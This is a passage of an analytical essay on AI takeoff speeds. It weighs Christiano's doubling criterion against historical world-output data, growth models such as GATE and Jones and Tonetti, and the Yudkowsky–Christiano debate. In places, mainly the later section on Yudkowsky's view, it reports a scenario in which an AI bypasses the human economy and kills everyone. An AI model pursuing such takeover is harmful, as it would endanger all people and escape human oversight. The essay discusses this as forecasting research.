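Christiano gave other reasons to expect a slower takeoff. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the supply of labour won't double the rate of progress. People who work on the same problem also get in each other's way. And part of AI's recent growth came from a rapid rise in investment, which will be harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

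There are also reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on AI research, though few people do. If half of AI's output went into improving AI, progress could accelerate when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the whole workforce. The economic return on running more AI systems was also very small when he wrote, and he expected it to rise to at least the return on adding workers. AI's contribution to output could then accelerate even if the technology improved at a steady rate.

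He thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the conclusion would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

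## Whether world output has ever doubled without a slower doubling first

World output has never doubled in a single year, so there is no record of what preceded a one-year doubling. But the criterion compares two doublings, and the same comparison can be made at slower speeds. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo examines whether output has ever doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less. A fast takeoff is the case where n is one.

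### Two exceptions around the start of farming

Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). Nearly every doubling in them had a fast enough doubling before it. The two exceptions are both very early. These are DeLong's preferred estimates for the period:

| Year | Population (millions) | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) |
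|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.37 |
| 8000 BC | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.51 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.77 |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 1.59 |

The clearer exception is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. In the 4,000 years before it, output grew by only 79%, and growth before that was even slower.

The other exception is the doubling between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, which took 6,000 years and so needed an earlier doubling within 24,000 years to fit the pattern. At the pace output grew before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. AI Impacts treats this exception as likely but not certain because the early record is sparse. DeLong has no estimates between 300,000 BC and 25,000 BC, so the human population could have doubled and shrunk again in that time without his figures showing it.

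The doubling after 1300 is not a third exception, because on DeLong's figures output had already more than doubled between 1000 and 500 BC. After that, only a doubling in less than about 125 years could have been an exception.

World output did double that fast during the industrial revolution, but growth sped up gradually first. In DeLong's preferred series, output doubled between 1800 and 1850, and the previous doubling took about 130 years, less than three times as long.

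### Christiano's correction

In an online discussion in 2021, Christiano said he had set the threshold roughly so that a fast takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed to the two exceptions, he agreed that he had been wrong. He then said he had meant the threshold to be faster than precedent, but that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He no longer remembered exactly how he had chosen it. He was also somewhat sceptical of the ancient figures and suspected that later revisions would make the early accelerations look more gradual, though he did not expect a fourfold change to look crazy even then.

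Small revisions to DeLong's estimates would not remove the exceptions. If output in 4000 BC was 12% higher than he thought, it had doubled in the 4,000 years since 8000 BC, and the doubling that followed is no longer an exception. But the 4,000-year doubling then becomes one, because there is no sign of a doubling within the 16,000 years before it. The doubling time fell from about 45,000 years to about 1,000, a factor of 45. A fall that large takes at least three steps if no step is larger than fourfold, and DeLong's estimates allow only two. To remove the exceptions, historians would have to find roughly one more doubling of output, or much faster growth before farming.

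### How good the ancient figures are

Estimates of past world output are too uncertain to rule out a doubling without a slower one first. DeLong multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person, but for most of history he had no direct evidence of world income. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, he found, world population grew faster when income was higher, so he used that relationship to infer earlier incomes from earlier population growth. In the 2014 Equitable Growth reprint of the paper, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning that slow population growth meant people lived close to subsistence. He also cited skeletal evidence that suggests people in farming societies were short and malnourished.

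David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a different series for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He objected that DeLong had taken a relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence and applied it to a period when they were not. DeLong's method also matched poorly with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison thought that income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, while DeLong's method has it rising substantially.

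The clearer exception also appears in Roodman's series, where output doubles between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other does not, because output grows by only 79% between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Roodman's series only weakly confirms the clearer exception, because it uses nearly the same population figures as DeLong's for this period. Roodman explains that global population estimates rarely differ by more than 30% because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One database he uses gives an uncertainty of 100% in either direction for 10,000 BC.

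DeLong mentions one conflicting estimate, which puts the population around 5000 BC at about eight times the usual figure. If that estimate is right, population doubled about three times in the 3,000 years after 8000 BC, so the acceleration came earlier but was still abrupt.

The meaning of "output" in this period is also debatable. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) points out that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. In practice, estimated output in 4000 BC is a rough population count multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. The main exception is therefore a claim that the human population rose from 7 million to 14 million in a thousand years, after growing much more slowly.

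### A smooth curve or a series of jumps

Two exceptions are weak evidence about the general pattern, and researchers have fitted quite different curves to it. In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as in the equation with the exponent B, and random shocks represent events such as plagues. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as long as the next, so successive doubling times shrink by about a third.

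That is far below the boundary of B = 2. If growth followed this curve without shocks, the four doublings before the first one-year doubling would take about 4.6, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 years, so takeoff would easily count as slow. Errors in the ancient data change the estimate fairly little. When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. A rougher analysis by AI Impacts, using DeLong's data, implies a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

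The curve fits the long-run average better than the sharpest accelerations. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the model's simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier rapid growth. Three such results in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

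Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, had already proposed a model with such breaks. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he describes history as three periods of steady growth, each with its own doubling time:

| Mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time much shorter than any the world has yet achieved, because he thinks the transition to industry is still incomplete. In his model, farming competed with hunting for land and labour and mostly replaced it, and the transition was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, which made the transition to industry smoother. This fits Kokotajlo's check, where farming produces exceptions and industry does not, although both relied on DeLong's data.

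Hanson then considers another transition like the earlier ones, in which output might eventually double every two or three weeks. He simulates a case that starts in 2041 and is as smooth as the transition to industry. The new mode raises the growth rate by 6% of its usual value in the first year, up from less than 0.4% the year before. If its effect kept multiplying at anything like that pace, it would add very little growth until just before the first one-year doubling. The industrial mode alone takes at least 6.3 years to double output, so there would be no four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast despite being smooth by historical standards.

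Roodman's curve suggests a slow takeoff and Hanson's modes a fast one, though both fit much of the same history. Hanson's model fits his data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple accelerating curve, but it has more parameters. More importantly, he predicts a third transition between economic modes from only two earlier ones. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

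### The slowdown since about 1970

Neither model predicted recent growth well. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled in the 14 years to 1973, but the next doubling took about 23 years. Output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. Growth has therefore been slower since 1973 than it was in the 1960s, although the economy is now several times larger.

Roodman's median estimate for when output would become infinite is 2047, which he takes as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. But his fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year at the level output had reached in 2019, when actual growth was about 3%. With the same exponent but the actual growth rate, output would become infinite in about 60 years instead of 25. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* notes that the predicted date has moved later for decades as new data have come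 in.

One explanation is that larger output used to support a larger population, which produced more ideas and so more output, until richer families began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest countries. Another possibility is that productivity does not naturally grow exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that it tends to rise by similar amounts each year, not similar percentages. In Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), these yearly amounts jump around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which again looks more like a series of breaks than a smooth curve.

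Growth could still accelerate again, but the slowdown makes it harder to treat a slow takeoff as the continuation of an existing trend. If AI causes a takeoff, it will probably start from growth that has been flat or falling, and how growth accelerates will depend on AI rather than on the average of the past 12,000 years.

### Guyana and Libya

Individual countries have grown at speeds much closer to those in the criterion. According to the IMF's *Guyana* (2025), Guyana's real GDP grew by an average of 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world, mainly because of offshore oil. At that rate output doubles in about 1.8 years and roughly triples in three. In 2017, before oil production began, growth was 2.1%, according to the IMF's *Guyana* (2018).

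Guyana is a better test of Christiano's version with eight-year and two-year doublings than of the version with a one-year doubling. The result depends on how much output grew in 2020 and 2021, the first two full years of oil production. If output grew about 2% a year before then, it had to rise by more than three-quarters in those two years to complete an eight-year doubling before 2022.

Guyana's case shows that a small economy's officially measured output can grow extremely fast when a valuable new industry arrives. The country, which has about a million people, could bring in foreign companies and equipment and sell its oil abroad, without waiting for its own economy to produce the equipment or buy the oil. The world as a whole has no outside suppliers or customers, so it would have to build the factories, chips and power stations for a takeoff itself.

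Libya's output roughly doubled in 2012, but only because the civil war of the previous year had shut down most of its oil production. The wells, pipelines and customers already existed. A test of takeoff should exclude such recoveries because they provide almost no evidence of how quickly an economy can grow beyond its previous peak.

### What precedent can say about AI

Growth has probably accelerated as sharply, relative to its own past, as it would in a fast takeoff at least once, which undermines the argument that such an acceleration would be unprecedented. But counting doublings is a poor way to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff. On DeLong's preferred figures, world output doubled about 17 times between 10,000 BC and 2000, and two of these doublings were exceptions. Both belong to the spread of farming, so one could equally count one sharp transition out of the two great economic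 transitions. Neither two in 17 nor one in two is a good estimate for AI, which would be a third transition with a different cause.

The comparison also assumes that a takeoff can repeat an earlier one at a higher speed. The doubling after 4000 BC took about 40 generations, long enough for farmers to clear land and raise children who cleared more. A thousand times faster, it would take about a year. AI systems can be copied without waiting for children to grow up, but a power station started today that takes four years to build can't contribute to a one-year doubling that begins next year. Past doublings give no reason to think that construction times will shrink by the same factor as everything else.

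## What growth models say about the path from slow to fast doublings

Growth models show how sharply output would accelerate under a given set of assumptions about AI. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review these models and sort them by what AI contributes. In some, AI helps to produce goods and services, so that capital can "self-replicate". This usually speeds up growth and lowers the share of income that goes to workers. In others, AI produces knowledge, so that capital can "self-improve", and growth speeds up further. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

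Whether takeoff counts as slow or fast under the doubling criterion depends on how long the economy spends growing at intermediate rates. A model can predict enormous growth without showing how long that period lasts.

### Machines that build machines

Adding machines today doesn't raise output much unless the workforce grows too. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical estimate, under which doubling the world's capital with the same workforce raises output by only 27%. Doubling the workforce as well would double output, but the world can't quickly add another three billion workers.

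If AI and robots could do all the work, labour would become something that investors could buy. Output would then be proportional to the stock of machines, including the computers that run the AI:

Y = AK

Here K is the value of the machines and A is how much output a dollar's worth of them produces in a year. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, then the capital stock and output both grow at the rate

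g = sA − δ

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output, investment of 20% of output and depreciation of 5% a year. Output per unit of capital, A, is then 0.4, and growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Replacing every worker with a machine would therefore speed up growth only if the machines were cheap enough, relative to what they produce, to raise A above 0.4.

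A four-year doubling requires continuous growth of about 17% a year, and a one-year doubling requires about 69%. With the same investment and depreciation, machines would have to produce output worth their own cost in about 11 months for a four-year doubling and in a little over three months for a one-year doubling. If the economy invested half its output, they could take 27 months and eight months, respectively.

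The growth rate stays constant as long as s, A and δ do. Self-reproducing capital can therefore raise the growth rate to a new level but can't keep raising it. If that level is 30%, output never doubles within a year, so the takeoff counts as neither slow nor fast under the criterion. If it is 100%, the classification depends on how quickly machines replace human workers. An overnight switch would be a fast takeoff, whereas one spread over twenty years would probably be a slow one.

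Building capital quickly also costs more. In *GATE*, the cost of installing new capital I when the existing stock is K is I + aI²/(2K), with a set to one year by default. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% more than the normal price, while adding 100% costs 50% more. This makes one-year doublings much harder to reach than four-year doublings, though the formula leaves out construction times that more spending can't shorten.

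### AI that speeds up research

Growth can keep accelerating if A itself rises, because better designs let the same value of machines produce more. A common way to model this makes the growth rate of ideas depend on research spending and on how many ideas people have already found. Jones and Tonetti use

growth rate of Q = qR / Q³

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is a constant. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much spending to keep ideas growing at the same rate. But ideas raise output, which pays for more research, so growth accelerates if spending rises faster than ideas get harder to find.

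In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti illustrate this race with a single equation:

dX/dt = gX^Φ

Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is below one, growth slows as X rises, unless something else, such as a growing population, sustains it. If Φ equals one, the growth rate is constant. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates until X becomes infinite after 1 / ((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. As with Roodman's model, the date when X becomes infinite is not a literal forecast.

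This is the accelerating equation used earlier to find the boundary of the doubling criterion, with B equal to Φ − 1. Output can therefore reach infinity in finite time and still count as a slow takeoff, as long as Φ is no more than 3. With Φ at 1.4 and initial growth of 1.4%, output reaches infinity in about 178 years, and each doubling takes only about a third longer than the next.

Research feedback and self-reproducing capital can also operate together. Suppose machines do all the work, so that Y = AK, and A is proportional to Q^θ. Solving these equations together with Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas, which they don't do for this purpose, shows that growth close to the infinite date rises with output according to

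B = θ / (θ + 3)

This is less than one no matter how strongly ideas improve machines. Each doubling takes less than twice as long as the next, well within the fourfold limit. In this kind of model, a fast takeoff can only come from machines taking over the work suddenly, because the feedback that follows speeds up growth too gradually to produce one.

### The human half of the economy

AI will probably not automate every kind of work at once, and the remaining work could limit total output. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one good or task with another when their relative price changes.

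Suppose AI produces one half of what the economy needs, X, and people produce the other half, H. The standard function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ is

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1 and the function simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/H)

Both halves start at 1, so output is 1. Now let AI improve while the human half stays the same.

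| Output of the automated half | Total output | Share of spending that goes to the human half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% |

Unlimited productivity in half the economy doubles output exactly once. Making the automated half ten times as productive raises output by 82%, and any further productivity gains there add at most another 10%. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend almost all their money on what the human half produces, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease, and further growth has to come from that half.

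Workers who lose their jobs in the automated half could move to the human half. If all of them did, the human half's workforce would double and the limit on output would rise from 2 to 4. So the ease of changing jobs matters in these models even when AI is far more productive than any worker.

Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for the gain. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of spending, unlimited productivity in those tasks multiplies output by

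(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

if nothing else changes. The formula gives very different answers for values of σ that economists might reasonably disagree about:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | Half of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

The middle column is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for all the work a person could do remotely with a computer. At an elasticity of 0.3, doing all of it with unlimited productivity would raise output by less than six years of ordinary growth would. At 0.75 it would more than triple output, and the gain grows without limit as the elasticity approaches one.

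These are one-off gains, so on their own they cannot produce the repeated doublings of a takeoff. But AI can also remove bottlenecks by learning to do the remaining tasks, and the calibrated models differ mainly in how soon it does so. (All of them start from a fixed list of tasks, although new goods can bring new bottlenecks.)

### GATE: fast growth with most tasks still human

GATE is a simulation of the world economy built by Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. In each simulated year, investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and algorithms. This raises effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of tasks and there are more digital workers for each task, so output rises and part of it pays for more AI.

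The tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. A single imaginary planner decides how much the world invests, knowing exactly how AI will progress.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, a common but disputed threshold for explosive growth, requires AI that can do about 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more.

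The bottleneck formula helps explain this. Bottlenecks limit the size of the gain from automation, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. Suppose AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing 30% of them with unlimited productivity, and all the workers it displaces move to the other 70%. With GATE's default values, output rises by about 80% before anyone builds more ordinary capital. That adds about 2% a year to growth if it takes thirty years, and about 22% a year if it takes three.

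In the default simulation, growth is already 23% in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely to be right. One reason is that the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest real commitments at the time, was $500 billion.

Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to the model: developers fail to capture most of the benefits of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never change jobs. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% around the point of full automation.

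These results tie growth to the share of tasks that AI can do, so whether takeoff is slow depends on how quickly that share rises. As with paths A and B earlier, a modest difference in growth over the four years before the first one-year doubling can determine whether takeoff counts as slow or fast.

The most important parameter is the compute gap, meaning the extra effective compute needed to do every task rather than just the first few. The smaller this gap, the sooner AI takes over most of the work after it becomes useful. In models based mainly on accumulating machines, growth often levels off after full automation, so world output may never double within a single year.

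GATE leaves out several things that would change the path. It has no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and companies using it for that task, which makes growth arrive too early. It also treats physical and cognitive tasks alike, although progress in robotics has been slower. But it slows growth by holding general productivity constant, so AI research improves chips and algorithms but not medicine, materials or factory design. Its creators left out that feedback partly because it often makes output infinite, which their method for calculating the planner's choices can't handle.

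The simulation is also a poor test of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable while output barely moves, because the model rules this out from the start. Potlogea and Ho note that AI software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the simulated economy is allowed to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

### Jones and Tonetti: a slow acceleration

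Jones and Tonetti start from the history of automation in the United States and get a much more gradual result. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines did in different years. For private business, the estimated fraction rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

They found that machines improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people improved at theirs, and that most of the productivity growth after 1950 came from handing more tasks to machines. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even with those machines still improving.

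Two simulations of future growth combine bottlenecks with research feedback and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3. One assumes that past trends in private business continue, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
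| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual growth in the central case | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the central case, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero. If people must always do at least 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the private business simulation, the 3% floor makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell early on from the economy whether the last bottlenecks were permanent.

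The private business simulation does not clearly count as a slow or a fast takeoff under the doubling criterion. Growth of 19% per person, plus population growth of 1%, would double output in a little under four years, but never in one year. Even the four-year doubling would be far in the future, since income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

The takeoff in the computer simulation looks clearly slow. If growth is 9.6% in 2040 and income becomes infinite in 2060, the simple accelerating equation fits with B at about 0.5. Output would then grow more than fourfold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, while a slow takeoff requires only twofold growth. This calculation is rough because the full simulation doesn't follow that equation exactly, but growth would have to change very abruptly after 2040 to make the takeoff fast.

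Even with feedback this strong, the full simulation takes nearly 40 years to reach infinity. The single equation, with Φ at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, would reach it in about 22. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to bottlenecks they call weak links, which hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all the work.

The elasticity of substitution and the speed of automation decide most of this, and neither is well known. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of feedback as

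Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year. With x at 1.7%, Φ is about 1 if the elasticity is 0.3 and about 1.3 if it is 0.5. In the January version, which used 0.5 for the elasticity, Jones and Tonetti found that continuing the history of private business led to infinite income. In the March version it doesn't. The forecasts for 2060 hardly changed, since the January version had income per person 19% above trend instead of 13%, but the long-run future went from unlimited acceleration to a steady 19%.

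The automation estimates are no more reliable. Jones and Tonetti, who describe their paper as preliminary, call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider. The post puts growth in their fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, a figure presumably taken from a later version of their paper. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, since even the computer industry automated its work without machines that could do most of what people do. A model fitted to that record will show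 the remaining tasks being automated gradually unless someone builds in sudden automation.

### Davidson: what AI can do and what it changes

Tom Davidson directly modelled how AI takes over cognitive work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. As in GATE, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. AI also takes over a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which lets it do the next tasks sooner. His central estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

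Davidson's three-year figure is for AI capability, so it doesn't make the takeoff fast by Christiano's test, even though it is under four years. Davidson separates capability from impact, which is how quickly AI changes the world. Companies might take years to put to use what AI could already do, so the first one-year doubling might come well after AI could do every cognitive task, leaving time for a four-year doubling first.

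Bottlenecks could keep output from growing as fast as AI improves, even if companies adopted AI immediately. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, unlimited productivity in all remote computer work raises output by only 50% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI could then go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in three years without output doubling even once. Further growth would require robots, new discoveries or workers moving into physical jobs. If the elasticity is 0.75, output more than triples, and a one-year doubling could easily happen within those three years. The takeoff would then be slow only if AI had already doubled output over the previous four years, when it could do much less.

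The compute gap affects capability in Davidson's model, as it does in GATE. If AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do the first 20%, crossing the gap in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold each year. If it needs only 100 times as much, the same growth rate would close the gap in a year and a half. But the path of output also depends on deployment lags and the elasticity of substitution, so even a perfect forecast of the time needed to cross the gap would not determine whether takeoff is slow or fast by the doubling criterion.

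A gap between capability and output also matters for safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its risks forward. Almost every link has to improve before growth accelerates, but breaking one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP and still help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

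## The prediction that output barely moves before a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky also expects an AI that adds little to GDP but can do great damage, though on a far larger scale. He thinks world output will keep growing at close to its usual rate until an AI kills everyone. He expects no year of 30% or 3,000% growth before then, because an AI that powerful will have no use for the human economy.

Yudkowsky set out this forecast on 14 September 2021, first in a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then in a conversation with him. Both appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano. The two men resumed the argument six days later, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. That discussion appears in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

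Yudkowsky agrees that world output changes smoothly. He attributes this to output being the sum of many small things and to production having many stages, any of which can be a bottleneck. He concludes that AI will hardly change output until it can bypass the economy, for example by building microscopic machines that need no factories, permits or customers.

The growth models contain similar bottlenecks, but in those models output speeds up as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Yudkowsky expects AI to stop needing people before that happens. His forecast therefore depends on AI not raising growth much in the years beforehand, and he gives several reasons why it wouldn't.

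### Rules that technology can't get past

Yudkowsky thinks that small amounts of cleverness fail in the economy and that only inventions clever enough to get around the rules succeed. His complaint that a vaccine takes a day to design and years to approve is one example. A 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would still have been illegal. Bitcoin succeeded, holding off regulators for long enough to grow to a trillion dollars.

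Cars that can handle 99% of road situations are almost worthless today, he says, but they would work well in a new, fenced city with no other traffic. Hardly anyone can get permission to build such a city. He thinks a world with open borders and few limits on housing and medicine could plausibly double its output before AGI had much effect, though maybe not within four years. In our world, he expects the company that destroys humanity to have the technology for a true self-driving car, but he thinks regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

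The economist Eli Dourado made a fuller case in *Heretical thoughts on AI* in January 2023. He goes through four large sectors, mostly in the United States, and argues that AI can't solve their main problems.

| Sector | What holds it back | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local limits on land use, and agents who still take nearly 6% of the price of most homes | Perhaps construction, though he doubts it |
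| Energy | Years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits | Exploration, turbine design, new materials and batteries |
| Transport | Crewing rules, a ban on supersonic flight over land, very high building costs | Vehicle design, and automation where the law allows it |
| Health | Clinical trials, whose cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 | Bringing drugs to market more cheaply |

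Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt media, where nobody needs a permit. But media makes up only about 2% of world output, so doubling its value would produce a one-time increase of about 2% in the total. As a teenager, he watched an online video at one frame per second and wrongly decided that the technology would never work. He thinks he would have been right to say that online video would never contribute much to growth.

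Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes a similar view. It adds that AI research might give people decades more healthy life, which could matter more to them than any effect on growth.

*Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a reply to Dourado, supposes that all his sectors stagnate and estimates that semiconductors alone could become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if the industry grew by 30% a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100%. The arithmetic is reasonable. An industry that doubles every year adds three percentage points to world growth once it makes up 3% of output. That would only raise world growth to about 6%, but if the industry kept doubling, world output would complete a four-year doubling about five years later. The hard part is finding enough factories and electricity, and energy is one of the sectors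 that Dourado expects to stagnate.

Christiano claimed that at least some governments would allow rapid building. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought regulators across the developed world almost always made the same mistakes. Neither man had evidence about how governments would behave if a neighbouring country were growing at 20% a year.

In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, a speaker says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected don't seem to exist so far. This counts against the idea that companies are slow to adopt every new tool. But Yudkowsky made an exception for lightly regulated products, saying that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something like coding assistants or AI companions. Whether AI speeds up house building or drug approval would be a better test of his view.

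Even if Dourado is right, AI itself could advance gradually. If the obstacles are never overcome, growth stays near 3% and takeoff is neither slow nor fast by the criterion. If AI improves gradually for twenty years without overcoming the obstacles, and then overcomes them all within a year or two, takeoff is fast by the criterion. One reader pointed out that the essay is an argument against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, and leaves open a slow takeoff without them.

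### Abilities that only matter past a threshold

Yudkowsky also thinks that many technologies have little effect until they reach a certain standard. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but those prototypes weren't just slower versions of it. AlphaFold became good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape only in its second version.

Christiano answered that the first aeroplane had little economic importance. People had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered, and by then the industry had many firms and steadier progress. He guessed that AlphaFold 2 was also worth fairly little. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by a return of ten times the cost in a case that someone had picked because it worked well.

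Christiano considered nuclear weapons the most abrupt plausible precedent, but the Manhattan Project still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky objected that even the atomic bomb can look like ordinary progress if one measures destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry instead of destruction per bomb. Because one measure can change smoothly while another jumps, Christiano's case requires both the underlying technology and its usefulness to improve smoothly.

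Christiano also changed his mind about DeepMind's jump in Go, which he had thought was worth a few years of ordinary progress. A week later, he went through the numbers. DeepMind estimated that its best system was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players' strength. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five. After adjusting for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano estimated that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule. He agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed in the same way, but he still thought such jumps became much rarer as a technology became more important and more people worked on it.

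### How fast self-improvement would begin

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, because AI may not have anything like a critical point. A chain reaction dies out because neutrons are lost, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has already made. Any AI that can keep finding improvements is above the critical point in some sense, even if each improvement takes a year.

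A simple equation, similar to one that a commenter on the exchange proposed, shows what this means for speed. Let Q be the quality of AI, let people improve it by a fixed amount h each year, and let AI improve itself in proportion to its quality:

dQ/dt = h + rQ

Starting from Q = 0, the solution is

Q = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

AI contributes as much as people do when rQ = h, which happens after ln 2 / r years. As people's contribution becomes negligible, the time AI takes to double in quality also approaches ln 2 / r years. So an AI that will eventually double every day must have gone from nothing to contributing as much as its human developers in one day. Since AI research has already taken decades, this model suggests a much slower start.

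The conclusion depends on r being constant. Yudkowsky claims that r jumps when someone finds the right design, as he thinks it did when human ancestors became able to do things that chimpanzees can't. The equation can't show whether that will happen, but it implies that his scenario needs a sudden change in how well AI can improve itself, not just ordinary feedback.

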